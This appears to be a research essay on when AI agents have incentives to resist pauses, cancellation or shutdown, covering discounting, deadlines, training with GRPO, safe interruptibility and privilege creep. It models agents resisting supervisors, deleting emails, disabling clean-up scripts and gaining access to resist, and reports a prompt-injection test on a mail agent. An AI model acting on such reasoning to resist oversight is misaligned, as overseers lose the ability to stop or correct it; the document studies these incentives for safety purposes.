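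Time already spent can also be a bad sign. Suppose an agent is looking for a fault, and there is a 50% chance that it can't find the fault at all. If it can, it has a 10% chance of succeeding in each hour. After 20 hours without success, the chance that it can find the fault has dropped from 50% to about 11%, so the agent has more reason to stop than when it began.

This argument applies to artificial agents as much as to people, but it doesn't make the time already spent a reason to continue. The agent's log records which components it has checked, and a new agent with the same log would reach the same conclusion. The number of hours spent is useful only as a summary of progress when better records are missing.

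In Baliga and Ely's theory, an investor remembers what a project cost to start but has forgotten how valuable it looked. Suppose a laboratory starts a project only if its forecast value is above the starting cost, and forecasts are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100 points. A project that cost 60 points to start must have had a forecast above 60, or 80 on average. One that cost 10 had an average forecast of 55. If finishing either one now costs 70 points, an investor who has only these figures should finish the first and drop the second. A high starting cost can also be a reason to stop, since a project that was expensive to start may be expensive in the long run. In Baliga and Ely's experiment, participants with full records tended to favour projects with low starting costs, and taking the records away made them favour projects with high starting costs.

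An agent may lack the forecast that justified its project. It can lose its early notes when a long project outgrows the amount of text it can consider at once, or take over from another agent that recorded the spending but not the reasons for it. Carrying on because of the amount already spent could then be sensible, since the spending suggests that the project once looked worthwhile. But a supervisor's order to stop is also evidence, and probably better evidence if the supervisor still has the original forecast. Keeping that forecast in the project files would remove the need to guess.

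### Reputation, budgets and other people's plans

McAfee and colleagues also mention reputation, and Doody explains in detail how it could make people honour sunk costs. Anyone who abandons a project reveals that they changed their mind or lost a bet, and others usually can't see whether the original decision was sound. They may conclude that the person is unpredictable or has poor judgement, and be less willing to team up with them. Doody suggests that people have therefore come to care about telling a flattering story of their past choices, even when nobody is watching.

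An artificial agent could have a similar incentive if developers or customers choose between agents by how often they finish what they start. But its overseers may be able to read its logs and judge the decision directly, which weakens its reason to hide a bad one. Reputation matters most when an agent chooses to give up. If the supervisor cancels the battery report because the funder has withdrawn, the cancellation isn't evidence that the agent is unreliable, but resisting the order might be. Weatherson compares a reputation for never giving up to throwing the steering wheel out of the window in a game of Chicken, which can force the other driver to swerve but is a terrible strategy if circumstances change.

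Limited budgets provide a simpler reason. Suppose the agent may run for 35 days in total and has used 21. The report needs 7 more days. At the start, the agent could have chosen a better project that takes 28 days, but it no longer has time for that. It would now lose more if the report were cancelled, because its best alternative is gone. The days already used matter only because they reduce the time left, so an agent with 14 days to run and no history would face the same choice.

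Other people's plans can also give an agent a reason to stick with its own. In Tewari's model, each change to a plan disrupts the people who rely on it. Suppose a new plan for the battery project would produce a report worth 5 more points but change 40 steps, while repairing the old plan would change only 10. If each change disrupts colleagues' work by the equivalent of 0.2 points, repairing the old plan spares them 6 points of disruption. That outweighs the 5 points the new plan would add, so the agent should keep the repaired plan. Tewari proves that if making a new plan takes no effort, the only reason to keep the old one is that others rely on it. A supervisor who cancels the project can release the agent from that commitment, or ask it to warn the people affected.

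According to the business school IESE, the psychologists Sher, Müller-Trede and McKenzie argue that people with incomplete preferences may have to pick arbitrarily between two options, and that sticking with their pick can be rational because it keeps their choices consistent. In Thornley's proposal, an agent has no preference between a short run and a long one. If such an agent came to treat a long run already under way as a choice it should stick to, progress could restore the reason to avoid shutdown that the design is meant to remove.

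## When does a long horizon make a pause cheap?

An agent with a long horizon has more to lose if its task is cancelled, but it also has more time to recover from a pause. If the supervisor stops the battery project for ten days and then restarts it with every file intact, the laboratory still gets its report. An agent that cares little about when the report arrives has little reason to object to the pause.

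### What waiting costs

A completion reward *R* that is *n* steps away is worth *R*γ<sup>*n*</sup> today. A pause of *d* steps pushes it back to *n* + *d* steps away, so the agent loses

*R*γ<sup>*n*</sup>(1 − γ<sup>*d*</sup>)

The bracketed term is the share of the task's current value that the pause removes, and it is the same however much work remains. The table shows what an agent loses from a pause when a 100-point report is 28 days away.

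| γ | Loss from cancellation | Loss from a ten-day pause | Share of current value lost to the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.2 | 3.4 | 65% |
| 0.97 | 42.6 | 11.2 | 26% |
| 0.99 | 75.5 | 7.2 | 9.6% |
| 0.999 | 97.2 | 1.0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0% |

Greater patience makes cancellation worse, but it always reduces the share of value lost to a pause. Measured in points, the loss from a pause at first rises with patience, because a very impatient agent barely values the report and so has little to lose. The loss peaks here at a γ of about 0.97, then falls as patience increases further. This doesn't conflict with Thornley's theorem about patient agents, which covers only permanent shutdown.

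A pause also takes away fewer points when the task is longer. With γ = 0.99, the ten-day pause takes away 7.2 points when the report is 28 days away, but only 0.6 when it is 280 days away.

These figures assume that the agent discounts by calendar time. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, ask whether advanced civilisations might sleep for more than a trillion years until the universe cools, because the same energy could then power up to 10<sup>30</sup> times as much computation. At any ordinary discount rate, even that gain would be worth practically nothing after such a long delay. But they argue that if a civilisation can hibernate, the relevant delay may be the time it experiences rather than the time that passes outside. Similarly, if an agent's γ applies to each action it takes, a pause adds no steps, so the agent loses nothing by pausing,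 whatever the value of γ.

The figures also apply only if the agent can continue from where it stopped, since a restart that destroys work can set the agent back far more than the wait does. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) reports tests of what agents built on language models need in order to resume. After a brief interruption, agents that could resume the same run recovered in all 72 matched comparisons, while those that couldn't resume never recovered. When the failure wiped the state held by the running program, a resume command wasn't enough, and recovery depended on a copy stored elsewhere.

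### Deadlines and slack

When a task has a deadline, a delay may have no effect on the reward or may eliminate it. Suppose the agent needs 80 days to write its report, which the laboratory will present at a conference on day 100. Finishing early brings no extra value, so the agent has 20 days of slack. A five-day pause near the start leaves 15 days of slack and doesn't reduce the reward's value at any γ, because the reward still arrives on day 100. If earlier delays have used 15 days, the same pause uses the last five and the agent finishes just in time. If they have used 16 or more, the agent misses the conference and loses the report's whole value, as it would if the supervisor had cancelled the task.

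Project managers call this margin "float". *Best Practice 7*, from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), defines total float as the time an activity can slip before it delays the estimated finish date. When an activity has no float left, any further delay usually moves the finish date by the same amount. GAO's *Definitions of Total Float and Free Float* adds that activities in a sequence share their float. If a schedule shows 20 days of float for each of four stages of the battery project, these are the same 20 days, and the first stage can use them all. GAO also warns that unreasonably high float may mean the schedule is missing a link between activities. An agent could believe it has plenty of slack because its plan doesn't show that another team has booked the only furnace.

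Even a pause that fits within the slack lowers the report's expected value, because it leaves less slack for later pauses. Suppose five-day pauses arrive at random, on average once per 40 days of work. With 20 days of slack, the agent can absorb four pauses and has about a 5% chance of missing the conference. If it loses five days on the first morning, it can absorb only three more, and the chance rises to about 14%. That first pause lowers the expected value of a 100-point report by about 9 points.

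Planners often set slack as a percentage of the work, so longer tasks get more slack. The next table assumes 25% slack and five-day pauses.

| Days of work | Days of slack | Pauses the task can absorb | Chance of missing the deadline, one pause per 40 days of work | Chance of missing the deadline, one pause per 10 days of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 10% | 33% |
| 80 | 20 | 4 | 5% | 90% |
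| 400 | 100 | 20 | 0.2% | over 99.9% |

A single five-day pause ruins a four-day task but hardly affects a 400-day one. However, a longer task is also paused more often, and over a long enough period the number of pauses settles close to the average. When slack grows in proportion to the task's length, a very long task will almost certainly succeed if pauses use less than the slack on average, and almost certainly fail if they use more. If planners instead give every project the same two spare days, a longer project has more chances to use them up.

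### Stream rewards that stop on a fixed date

When the end date is fixed, a more patient agent loses more from an immediate pause. Consider an agent whose contract pays 1 point a day for answering customers' questions until the end of the year. A ten-day pause removes ten days of reward that the agent can't earn back later. Discounted to the present, the agent loses 6.5 points at γ = 0.9, 9.6 at γ = 0.99 and almost 10 at γ = 0.999. As the agent becomes more patient, the loss approaches *d* × *r*, the length of the pause times the reward per step. Ten days is 10% of a 100-day contract and only 1% of a 1,000-day contract, but the agent loses the same ten days of reward in both. If the customer extends the contract by ten days to make up for the pause, a very patient agent loses almost nothing.

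The philosopher Toby Ord finds the same dependence on the end date in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. He models humanity's future as a curve showing the value achieved at each moment, and measures total value by the area under it, without discounting. If something external fixes the end, such as the sun burning out, a short delay to progress reduces total value by roughly the length of the delay times the difference between the final level of value and today's. This formula doesn't include the total length of the future. If the delay postpones the end by the same amount, this loss disappears.

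Ord subtracts today's level because people go on living during the delay. A paused agent earns nothing, so it loses the full final level for each day of delay. Suppose the customer-service agent earns 1 point a day in March but improves with practice and will earn 5 a day by December. A ten-day pause in March then loses about 50 points rather than 10, because it delays all the later improvement and leaves ten fewer days at the highest rate.

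### Delay and permanent loss in ethics

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) makes the best-known comparison between delay and permanent loss. He estimates how many people could live if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. Even on his most conservative estimate, each second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives. That seems to make speed the priority for a utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible.

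Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays people can realistically affect last years or decades. An existential catastrophe, which would destroy humanity or permanently cripple its potential, would eliminate nearly all of the future's value. He calculates that lowering the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. For example, if the future lasts a billion years and each year is equally valuable, 1% of its value equals ten million years.

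Ord (2020) reaches a similar view in *The precipice*. Some galaxies move beyond our reach each year, but the relative loss from a year's delay is only about one part in five billion, so he sees no case for a desperate rush. By that measure, saving a year would not justify adding even one in a billion to the chance of permanent failure.

An agent with values like these would readily accept long pauses. It would accept a thousand-year safety check if this removed a one-in-a-million risk to a future of more than a billion years. But it would also give up a great deal to avoid a tiny chance of cancellation, so its tolerance of delay doesn't mean it would accept being stopped permanently.

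The conclusion changes if the people who would benefit don't survive the wait. Some "person-affecting" views give priority to people who already exist, and Bostrom accepted in 2003 that speed matters too on such views. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares the risk of building superintelligent AI too soon with the risk that people die before it can help them. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would extend this to about 1,400. Waiting gives researchers time to make the AI safer, but in most of his basic scenarios the best delay ranges from zero to a few years.

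If life after the launch would be longer but no better, a 3% annual discount rate lengthens the best delay, because the extra centuries of life count for less. The best delay is therefore shorter for more patient people, although patience usually favors waiting. Delay is a permanent loss for anyone who dies during the wait.

### When a pause may become permanent

Supervisors can't always guarantee that paused work will resume. Bostrom's 2026 paper lists ways in which a pause in AI development could go wrong, including a brief moratorium that "calcifies into a de facto permaban" or one that governments keep extending without ever making it official. Smaller projects may also never resume if the budget lapses or the people who understood them leave.

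If *q* is the chance that a paused task never resumes, the agent expects to lose this share of its current value:

1 − (1 − *q*)γ<sup>*d*</sup>

The risk of permanence costs as much as the delay itself when

*q* = 1/γ<sup>*d*</sup> − 1

For a ten-day pause, this break-even probability is 10.6% at γ = 0.99 and 1.0% at γ = 0.999. At γ = 0.9, no probability is high enough, because waiting alone removes more than half the task's value. A very patient agent should therefore care much more about whether the task will resume than about when. At γ = 0.999, a 2% chance that the pause is permanent reduces the task's expected value by twice as much as the ten-day wait does.

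Whether the agent should accept the pause also depends on how much it would lose by resisting. Suppose the report is worth 100 points to it today, and it could certainly prevent the pause but would lose 20 points by doing so. Accepting is better when *q* is below 1 − 0.8/γ<sup>*d*</sup>, which is 11.5% at γ = 0.99 and 19.2% at γ = 0.999. At γ = 1 the threshold is 20%, where the expected loss from a permanent pause equals the 20 points lost by resisting. At γ = 0.9, the agent would do better to resist even if the task were certain to resume.

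Supervisors can lower the agent's estimate of *q*, the chance that a paused project never resumes, by giving a restart date, reserving the computers and consistently resuming paused projects. If a laboratory has resumed all of its last 50 paused projects, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard estimate, gives a 1 in 52 chance (about 2%) that the next one never resumes.

Open-ended pauses are harder to accept. If the funder has a 1% chance of losing interest on each day of a pause, this risk acts like extra discounting. An agent with γ = 1 then has as much reason to avoid the pause as an agent with γ = 0.99 whose project is certain to resume.

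### Rivals, decay and growth

A pause also does more harm when others keep working. Suppose the battery report is valuable only if the laboratory publishes first, and a rival has a 2% chance of publishing each day. With 28 days of work left, the laboratory has a 57% chance of winning. A ten-day pause lowers this to 46%, so the report loses 18% of its expected value even if the agent is perfectly patient. The rival matters less if the agent only wants somebody to solve the problem, and a pause that applied equally to both laboratories would leave their order unchanged. Bostrom warns that a pause in AI development may move the work to less scrupulous developers or less cooperative countries.

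Sandberg and colleagues' sleeping civilisations face the same problem on a larger scale. Because civilisations that expand early can pre-empt later ones, they would gather resources before sleeping, and the plan works only if they can defend what they hold. An agent that can wait to use resources may still have a reason to secure them early. Similarly, the battery agent might accept a pause once it has reserved the furnace, but try to postpone the pause until then.

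An opportunity can also lose value without a rival. If the battery samples age so that each day's delay takes 1% off the report's value, a ten-day pause reduces that value by 9.6% at γ = 1. If the samples become useless after a week, the same pause reduces it to zero.

A longer horizon does little to reduce the share of reward lost to a pause if the agent's reward grows exponentially. An agent that earns a constant 1 point a day loses 2.7% of its total to a ten-day pause in a one-year contract, and 1.4% in a two-year contract. If its daily reward instead starts at 1 point and grows by 1% with each day of work, it loses about 9.7% over one year and 9.5% over two, assuming a fixed end date and no discounting. The loss itself rises from about 360 points to 13,500. Ord notes that a delay has this proportional effect when growth stays exponential to the end, but he doubts that value can grow this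 way over very long periods. An agent will also run out of customers eventually, and then a longer horizon again reduces the share lost to a pause.

### Many small pauses

A patient agent can have good reason to accept each pause in a series but not the whole series. At γ = 0.999, one ten-day pause reduces a task's value by 1%, while fifty reduce it by 39%. If each pause also has a 1% chance of becoming permanent, the task has about a 61% chance of surviving all fifty. So an agent might refuse a 20-point penalty to prevent one pause but accept it to stop its supervisor from ordering any more.

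Even if each delay is worthwhile on its own, repeated delays can mean that a project never finishes. Sandberg and colleagues discuss this as the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge", in which a patient civilisation never uses its resources because waiting always makes them go further. In their scenario, waiting helps only until the universe stops getting colder, so the civilisation eventually has no reason to wait. If a supervisor can keep postponing a project, it needs a similar stopping point, such as a date by which the supervisor must restart or cancel it.

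### Which interruptions a patient agent has reason to accept

Suppose a report is worth 100 points today to each of two agents, one with γ = 0.9 and one with γ = 0.999.

| Interruption | Expected loss, γ = 0.9 | Expected loss, γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-day pause within the slack before a fixed reward date | 0 | 0 |
| Ten-day pause, certain to resume | 65 | 1 |
| Ten-day pause, 10% chance of never resuming | 69 | 11 |
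| Ten-day pause, rival with a 2% chance of winning each day | 72 | 19 |
| Fifty ten-day pauses | 100 | 39 |
| Ten-day pause with no slack left before a final deadline | 100 | 100 |
| Cancellation | 100 | 100 |

If resisting loses the agent 15 points and always works, the patient agent has reason to accept the first three interruptions and the impatient one only the first. The figure for cancellation assumes that the agent still values the report after the project is cancelled. If it wants the report only because the laboratory does, it loses nothing when the project is cancelled. This may help explain why language models in *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) complied most reliably when told that the task itself had been cancelled.

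A patient agent may even choose to pause. Suppose better equipment arrives in ten days and would make the report worth 110 points instead of 100. Waiting is worth 108.9 points to an agent with γ = 0.999 but only 99.5 to one with γ = 0.99, so the first should ask its supervisor for the pause and the second should continue with its current equipment.

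## Does training on long tasks produce agents that look far ahead?

An agent resists a cancellation for the sake of a distant result only if that result affects its choices now. Developers don't set this directly. They choose tasks and a scoring rule, and then have to find out what kind of agent the training produced. "Long" can describe several different things along the way:

| Quantity | Battery project | What determines it |
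|---|---|---|
| Task length | Four weeks of a human expert's work | The task |
| Episode length | 3,000 actions over two days | The training set-up |
| Discount factor in training | 1 | The training set-up |
| Horizon of the trained agent | Unknown | Whatever the agent learned |

An agent trained in long, undiscounted episodes can complete long tasks and still plan only a short way ahead. During training, a high score at the end of an episode reinforces the agent's early actions. If episodes in which the agent backs up its files early tend to score better, the agent will back up its files more often, and it can learn this habit without ever considering the crash that makes backups useful.

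Habit and foresight produce the same behavior on familiar tasks but different behavior on unfamiliar ones. An agent with only the habit would keep making backups but would see nothing important in an email from a funder who wants to withdraw, whereas an agent that considers what will happen to the report might delete the email.

### Full credit until the run ends

Developers now train many language-model agents with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. The agent attempts a task, and a program checks the result, for example by running tests on the agent's code. A common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the agent attempts the same task several times. Each attempt receives an "advantage":

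advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

If two of four attempts succeed and score 1 while the others score 0, the successes have an advantage of +1 and the failures −1. Training then makes every action in the successful attempts more likely and every action in the failed ones less likely.

The usual version has no discounting within an attempt, so the first of 500 actions gets the same advantage as the last. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 per action, the first would get 0.7% as much as the last. Some developers add penalties for length or rewards for intermediate steps. The leading companies don't publish their full methods.

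The training objective therefore gives full weight to reward at any point before the time limit and none to reward after it. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) explain that the discount factor γ can equal 1 when episodes have a fixed maximum length, because the total reward stays finite, but that the objective then ignores everything after the limit. An agent that shared this objective would have a reason to avoid cancellation, but no reason to avoid a pause that left it time to finish. It would also have no reason to keep running after it received its score.

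### Time limits and true endings

Pardo and colleagues use a small example to show what such a cut-off can do. An agent earns nothing while it stays in one place. It can jump to a second place for 1 point, but it then loses 1 point at every later step and can't return. In a ten-step episode, the best plan is to wait for nine steps and jump on the tenth. If the episode then continued for another ten steps, the agent would be 9 points worse off than if it had never jumped.

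The same thing happened with a simulated one-legged robot that earned reward for hopping forward. When its input included the time remaining, the robot learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out. It would have fallen over if the simulation had continued.

Whether an agent learns this depends on how the training software treats the end of an episode. A robot that falls over has reached a true termination, after which there is no more reward to earn. A robot that is still hopping when the programmer's clock runs out has reached a truncation, and it could have earned more. For tasks that have no natural time limit, Pardo and colleagues recommend these learning targets for the last step:

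- after a termination, the reward *r*
- after a truncation, *r* + γ*V*, where *V* is the estimated value of continuing from the final state

For a robot that earns 1 point per step forever with γ = 0.99, *V* is 100. The last step before a truncation is then worth 1 + 99 = 100 points. If the software records the truncation as a termination, the same step is worth 1 point, and the robot learns to treat running out of time as a loss of 99 points.

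With the truncation rule, a robot trained in episodes of 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. Short episodes can therefore produce behaviour that keeps working for much longer than the episodes lasted. This is not evidence that the robot looks far ahead, since a robot can hop for two hours by keeping its balance at each step.

Most tasks for language-model agents have a true ending, such as handing in the report. But an agent may run out of time or reach the limit on how much text it can process. If the software scores these attempts as failures, the agent has a reason to hurry. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with a driver stuck nine places from an exit. At each step, staying in the queue has a 50% chance of gaining a place, while overtaking has an 80% chance but a 10% risk of a crash that ends the episode. With unlimited time, always staying in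 the queue is certain to succeed, while always overtaking succeeds about 35% of the time. With exactly nine steps, always staying succeeds 0.2% of the time and always overtaking 13%. The agent that was told how much time was left learned to take more risks when time was short.

### How training could teach an agent to avoid interruption

An agent can't avoid every interruption by finishing sooner, but it may be able to prevent some. Suppose a clean-up script halts half of all training runs before the agent finishes, and a halted run scores 0. In a group of eight attempts, the agent happens to disable the script in two, and both succeed. It leaves the script alone in the other six, of which three succeed and three are halted. Each success has an advantage of +0.77, and each halted run has an advantage of −1.29. The average advantage is +0.77 for disabling the script and −0.26 for leaving it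 alone, so training makes the agent more likely to disable it.

The agent could acquire a habit of disabling clean-up scripts without valuing survival, expecting the script to run or caring about anything beyond its next action. The habit might or might not extend to a supervisor's order to stop.

Training on long tasks can increase an agent's resistance to interruption even if it doesn't change how far ahead the agent looks. If a script might halt the run at any step, removing that risk is worth more in a longer task, assuming no discounting.

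The agent must be able to affect the interruption, though, and do so at least once. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that a trait that never appears during training can't spread. If the script runs on a machine the agent can't reach, no attempt will disable it. But large training runs give rare behaviour many chances to appear. An action with a 1 in 10,000 chance per attempt will occur about 100 times in a million attempts.

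Developers can also change how they score halted runs. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) considers turning off learning when someone presses the stop button. Here, that would mean dropping the three halted attempts. The other five all score 1, so every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing about the script. But supervisors tend to stop runs that are going badly, and dropping those runs would remove the penalty for the bad work that led to the stop.

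Developers can also treat the interruption as a truncation and credit the agent with what it would probably have achieved. Pardo and colleagues note that their rule works for any early ending that isn't part of the task. Hudson's rewritten goal, which scores each action as if the agent will refuse all updates, uses a similar estimate. The estimate has to be accurate, because if a run has a 60% chance of success but the developers credit it with 80%, the agent gains from being interrupted and may learn to provoke interruptions.

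### Safe interruptibility

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) look for learning methods that avoid this problem. In their model, pressing a button temporarily replaces the agent's policy with a fixed interruption policy, such as "stand still". An agent is safely interruptible if it eventually learns the policy that would be best without interruptions. It then has no learned tendency to prevent or seek interruptions.

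They find that Q-learning already has this property and that a similar method, Sarsa, needs a correction. Both methods estimate the value of each action from its immediate reward plus the value of what comes next. Q-learning uses the best action available in the next state:

*r* + γ max<sub>*a*′</sub> *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

Sarsa uses the action *a*′ that the agent actually takes there:

*r* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

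Suppose an agent can run a simulation on a slow computer for 6 points or a fast one for 10. When it chooses the fast one, there is a 50% chance that a supervisor makes it stand idle, which earns nothing. With γ = 1, Q-learning values choosing the fast computer at 10 points, because the best next action there is still to run the simulation. Sarsa averages the rewards the agent received, so it values that choice at 5 points and learns to choose the slow computer, where nobody interrupts. Safe Sarsa corrects this by replacing the forced action in the calculation with one the agent's own policy would have chosen.

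The guarantee for Q-learning holds only in the limit, after the agent has tried every action often enough. If the supervisor stepped in every time, the agent would never discover that the fast computer is worth 10 points. In the model, the button therefore works only with probability θ<sub>*t*</sub>. As *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains, θ<sub>*t*</sub> stays below 1 so that the agent can keep learning, but approaches 1 over time so that it eventually responds to interruptions. A developer who uses this scheme accepts that the button will sometimes fail early in training. The same paper adds that with several agents, interruptions can change the joint policy they learn.

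The result doesn't carry over easily to language models. It holds only if the software records an interruption as an action forced on the agent. If the software ends the episode with 0 points instead, the fast computer is worth 5 points on average even to a Q-learning agent. GRPO also has no step that substitutes the best next action for the one taken. Like Sarsa, it learns from what happened in each attempt.

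A language model can also have a reason to avoid interruption that it didn't learn from being interrupted. Its training data includes many accounts of cancelled projects, and it can infer that a cancelled project produces no report. Orseau and Armstrong extend their result to ideal agents that plan ahead by designing them to plan as if interruptions won't happen, but nobody designs a language model's reasoning that way.

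### Does looking ahead spread during training?

Foresight can become more common without being rewarded directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* models this process with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that relates the change in a trait to how strongly it is associated with reproductive success. In reinforcement learning, reward takes the place of reproductive success. One experiment used GRPO to train a simple policy on 512 prompts, with 16 possible actions for each. The reward depended on a hidden quality of each action, not on the trait. The trait still spread when it was positively correlated with quality, and it declined when the correlation was negative.

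If agents that consider later consequences do better on long tasks, training should make such reasoning more common. That seems likely for tasks in which an early mistake ruins the result hours later, but less likely for long tasks that an agent can complete by fixing whatever is currently broken.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, proposes a more general way to measure which training pressures make a trait spread. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many environments. Suppose developers divide 10,000 training updates equally among different kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind gets 1,000 updates if there are 10 kinds, but only 10 updates if there are 1,000. A strategy that helps on every kind can benefit from all 10,000 updates in both cases.

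Planning ahead is one strategy of this kind, and working out what the grader wants is another. An agent that cares only about its score has a horizon that ends when it receives the score. It might resist a cancellation that would leave it with 0, but it has no reason to protect a project for next month. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives a reason to expect training to favour this shorter horizon. An agent with a goal beyond training has to work out repeatedly that a good score now will help it later, while an agent that simply wants the score can skip this step. Training may remove reasoning that adds nothing to the reward. *Fitness-Seekers* also says it is far from certain that score-seeking agents will arise.

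The evidence that training on long tasks produces agents that look far ahead is mixed. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from several stages of one reinforcement learning run. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that its users or developers wanted another, and later versions sided with the grader more often. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate this with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Reinforcement learning apparently doesn't make every model favor its grader, and neither experiment tested how far ahead the models looked.

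### Do agents stay on course over long tasks?

Even an agent that considers distant outcomes has to keep pursuing the same one for its horizon to matter. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing something different each time. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias<sup>2</sup> + variance

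Suppose a battery will last 10 years. A model that always predicts 7 has a squared error of 9, all from bias. A model that predicts 7 half the time and 13 the other half also has a squared error of 9, but all from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence", which is 0% for the first model and 100% for the second.

Researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, software repairs and safety questions, usually at least 30 times per question. Error incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so they also compared attempts at the same question. Longer-than-median attempts were more incoherent than shorter ones, although both were about equally accurate.

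In another experiment, they trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models came closer to the target, but their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

These results are evidence against the idea that an agent will steadily pursue one unintended goal for weeks, but they are weaker evidence about interruption. Error-incoherence describes only failures, and it can rise while a model becomes more reliable. If total error falls from 20 to 4 and variance falls from 10 to 3, variance's share of the error rises from 50% to 75%. The models also date from 2025, and agents that now complete a week's worth of human work must be able to correct many of their own errors. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several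 attempts reduces variance. An agent usually can't reset the world and try again, but it can check its work against a written plan.

Varied behaviour can also serve a constant aim. An agent might keep a project going by deleting an email in one run, ignoring a message in another and copying its files elsewhere in a third. A measure based on its actions would make it look incoherent, even though its aim was the same each time. Hägele and colleagues also chose tasks whose scoring matched what the designers wanted. They expect bias to dominate in capable models if the training objective is wrong, as it would be if developers scored every halted run as a failure.

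*Apollo Update May 2026* (Apollo Research, 2026) lists how reinforcement learning on longer tasks affects models among the questions the organisation plans to study. One useful experiment would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one in episodes of at most 50 actions and the other in episodes of up to 500. Researchers could then offer both copies a small sacrifice now for a larger benefit after 1,000 actions. If the second copy accepted more often, and the two were equally good at the tasks, the longer episodes would have made it look further ahead as well as work for longer.

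## Does a long-running agent gain more means to resist interruption?

The laboratory's agent may be better placed to prevent a cancellation on day 21 than on day 1, even if it values its report no more. By day 21, its supervisor may have given it access to the laboratory's email, storage and computers, and colleagues may have built their own plans around its results. In the decision rule (*g* − *f*) × *L* > *C*, the agent's motive for resisting is *L*, the loss it faces. Better means make resistance easier, which lowers the cost *C*, or more likely to work, which lowers *f*, the chance that cancellation happens anyway.

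Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) similarly separates a system's capabilities and propensities (what it can do and what it tends to do) from the setting it is used in, the resources and opportunities within its reach, and its permissions. Everything in the second group can change while the model stays the same. An extra permission can also raise an agent's POWER, its ability to pursue many possible goals, without changing its goal.

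### The same motive at a lower cost

In the earlier example, the agent could lower the chance of losing its 100-point report from 80% to 30%, so resisting is worth 50 points. This gain is the same every day if γ is 1, success is otherwise certain and the work itself subtracts no points. Against this gain, the agent loses a fixed 20 points for disobeying, and it must also spend effort and take risks to get whatever access it needs.

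| Day | Gain from resisting | Penalty for disobeying | Cost of getting access | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 20 | 50 | −20 |
| 10 | 50 | 20 | 25 | +5 |
| 21 | 50 | 20 | 5 | +25 |

The agent complies on day 1 and resists on day 21, although its goal, patience and stakes are the same. Wider access might also make resistance more likely to work. If it reduced the chance of cancellation to 10%, resisting would be worth 70 points.

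With a 60-point penalty, the agent would comply on all three days, even if it gave up nothing to get access. Extra permissions also don't help the agent resist if an order to stop takes effect whatever it does, unless they include access to the stopping mechanism.

If an agent gains permissions as it works, resisting interruption becomes easier, which complicates any experiment on the effect of progress. Added permissions could explain why the agent complies early and resists late, but a researcher might conclude that it had become attached to its work. To separate these explanations, the researcher could give a new agent the old one's permissions as well as its files, or cut the old agent back to the permissions it had on day 1.

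### Permissions that nobody withdraws

"Privilege creep" is the security term for permissions that stay usable after the last step that needed them. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured it under four ways of granting permissions, using 12 artificial workflows of four to seven steps. Every step in a workflow needed a different permission. In the last column of the table, a permission counts once for each step at which the agent holds it without needing it.

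| When the agent has each permission | Average number left at the end | Average unneeded permissions, summed over all steps |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in the system, throughout | 22.3 | 117.3 |
| Everything the task needs, throughout | 5.5 | 26 |
| From the first step that needs it onwards | 5.5 | 13 |
| Only during the step that needs it | 0 | 0 |

The agent could complete every required step under all four arrangements, so the leftover permissions did not help it do the work. In a workflow like these with *n* steps, if permissions are granted as needed and never withdrawn, the number of unneeded permissions, summed over all steps, is *n*(*n* − 1)/2, or 45 for ten steps and 4,950 for a hundred. Real projects reuse permissions, which slows this growth. If the battery project needs only ten permissions in total, the agent never holds more than ten under this arrangement, however long the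 project runs.

Yu and colleagues also tested a small language model, Qwen2 7B, on a simulated mail task. After the model had sent an approved message, it received an untrusted delivery receipt containing an instruction to send another to an outsider. The second message went out in all nine runs in which the model still had permission to send, and in none of the three in which that permission had expired. Because the model was following someone else's instruction, the result bears only on its means to act, not on any incentive to resist interruption. The expiring permissions depended on the researchers knowing in advance what each step would need, which a supervisor of a four-week research project usually doesn't.

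Outside the laboratory, many organisations let idle agents keep their access. Pogorelec (2026), in *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*, reports on thousands of agents that Arrakis Security examined in its customers' systems over 12 weeks. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days and 44% had not run in 180 days, yet they kept their credentials and connections. Some of them run only monthly or quarterly. Nineteen percent of agents used keys or tokens that never expired.

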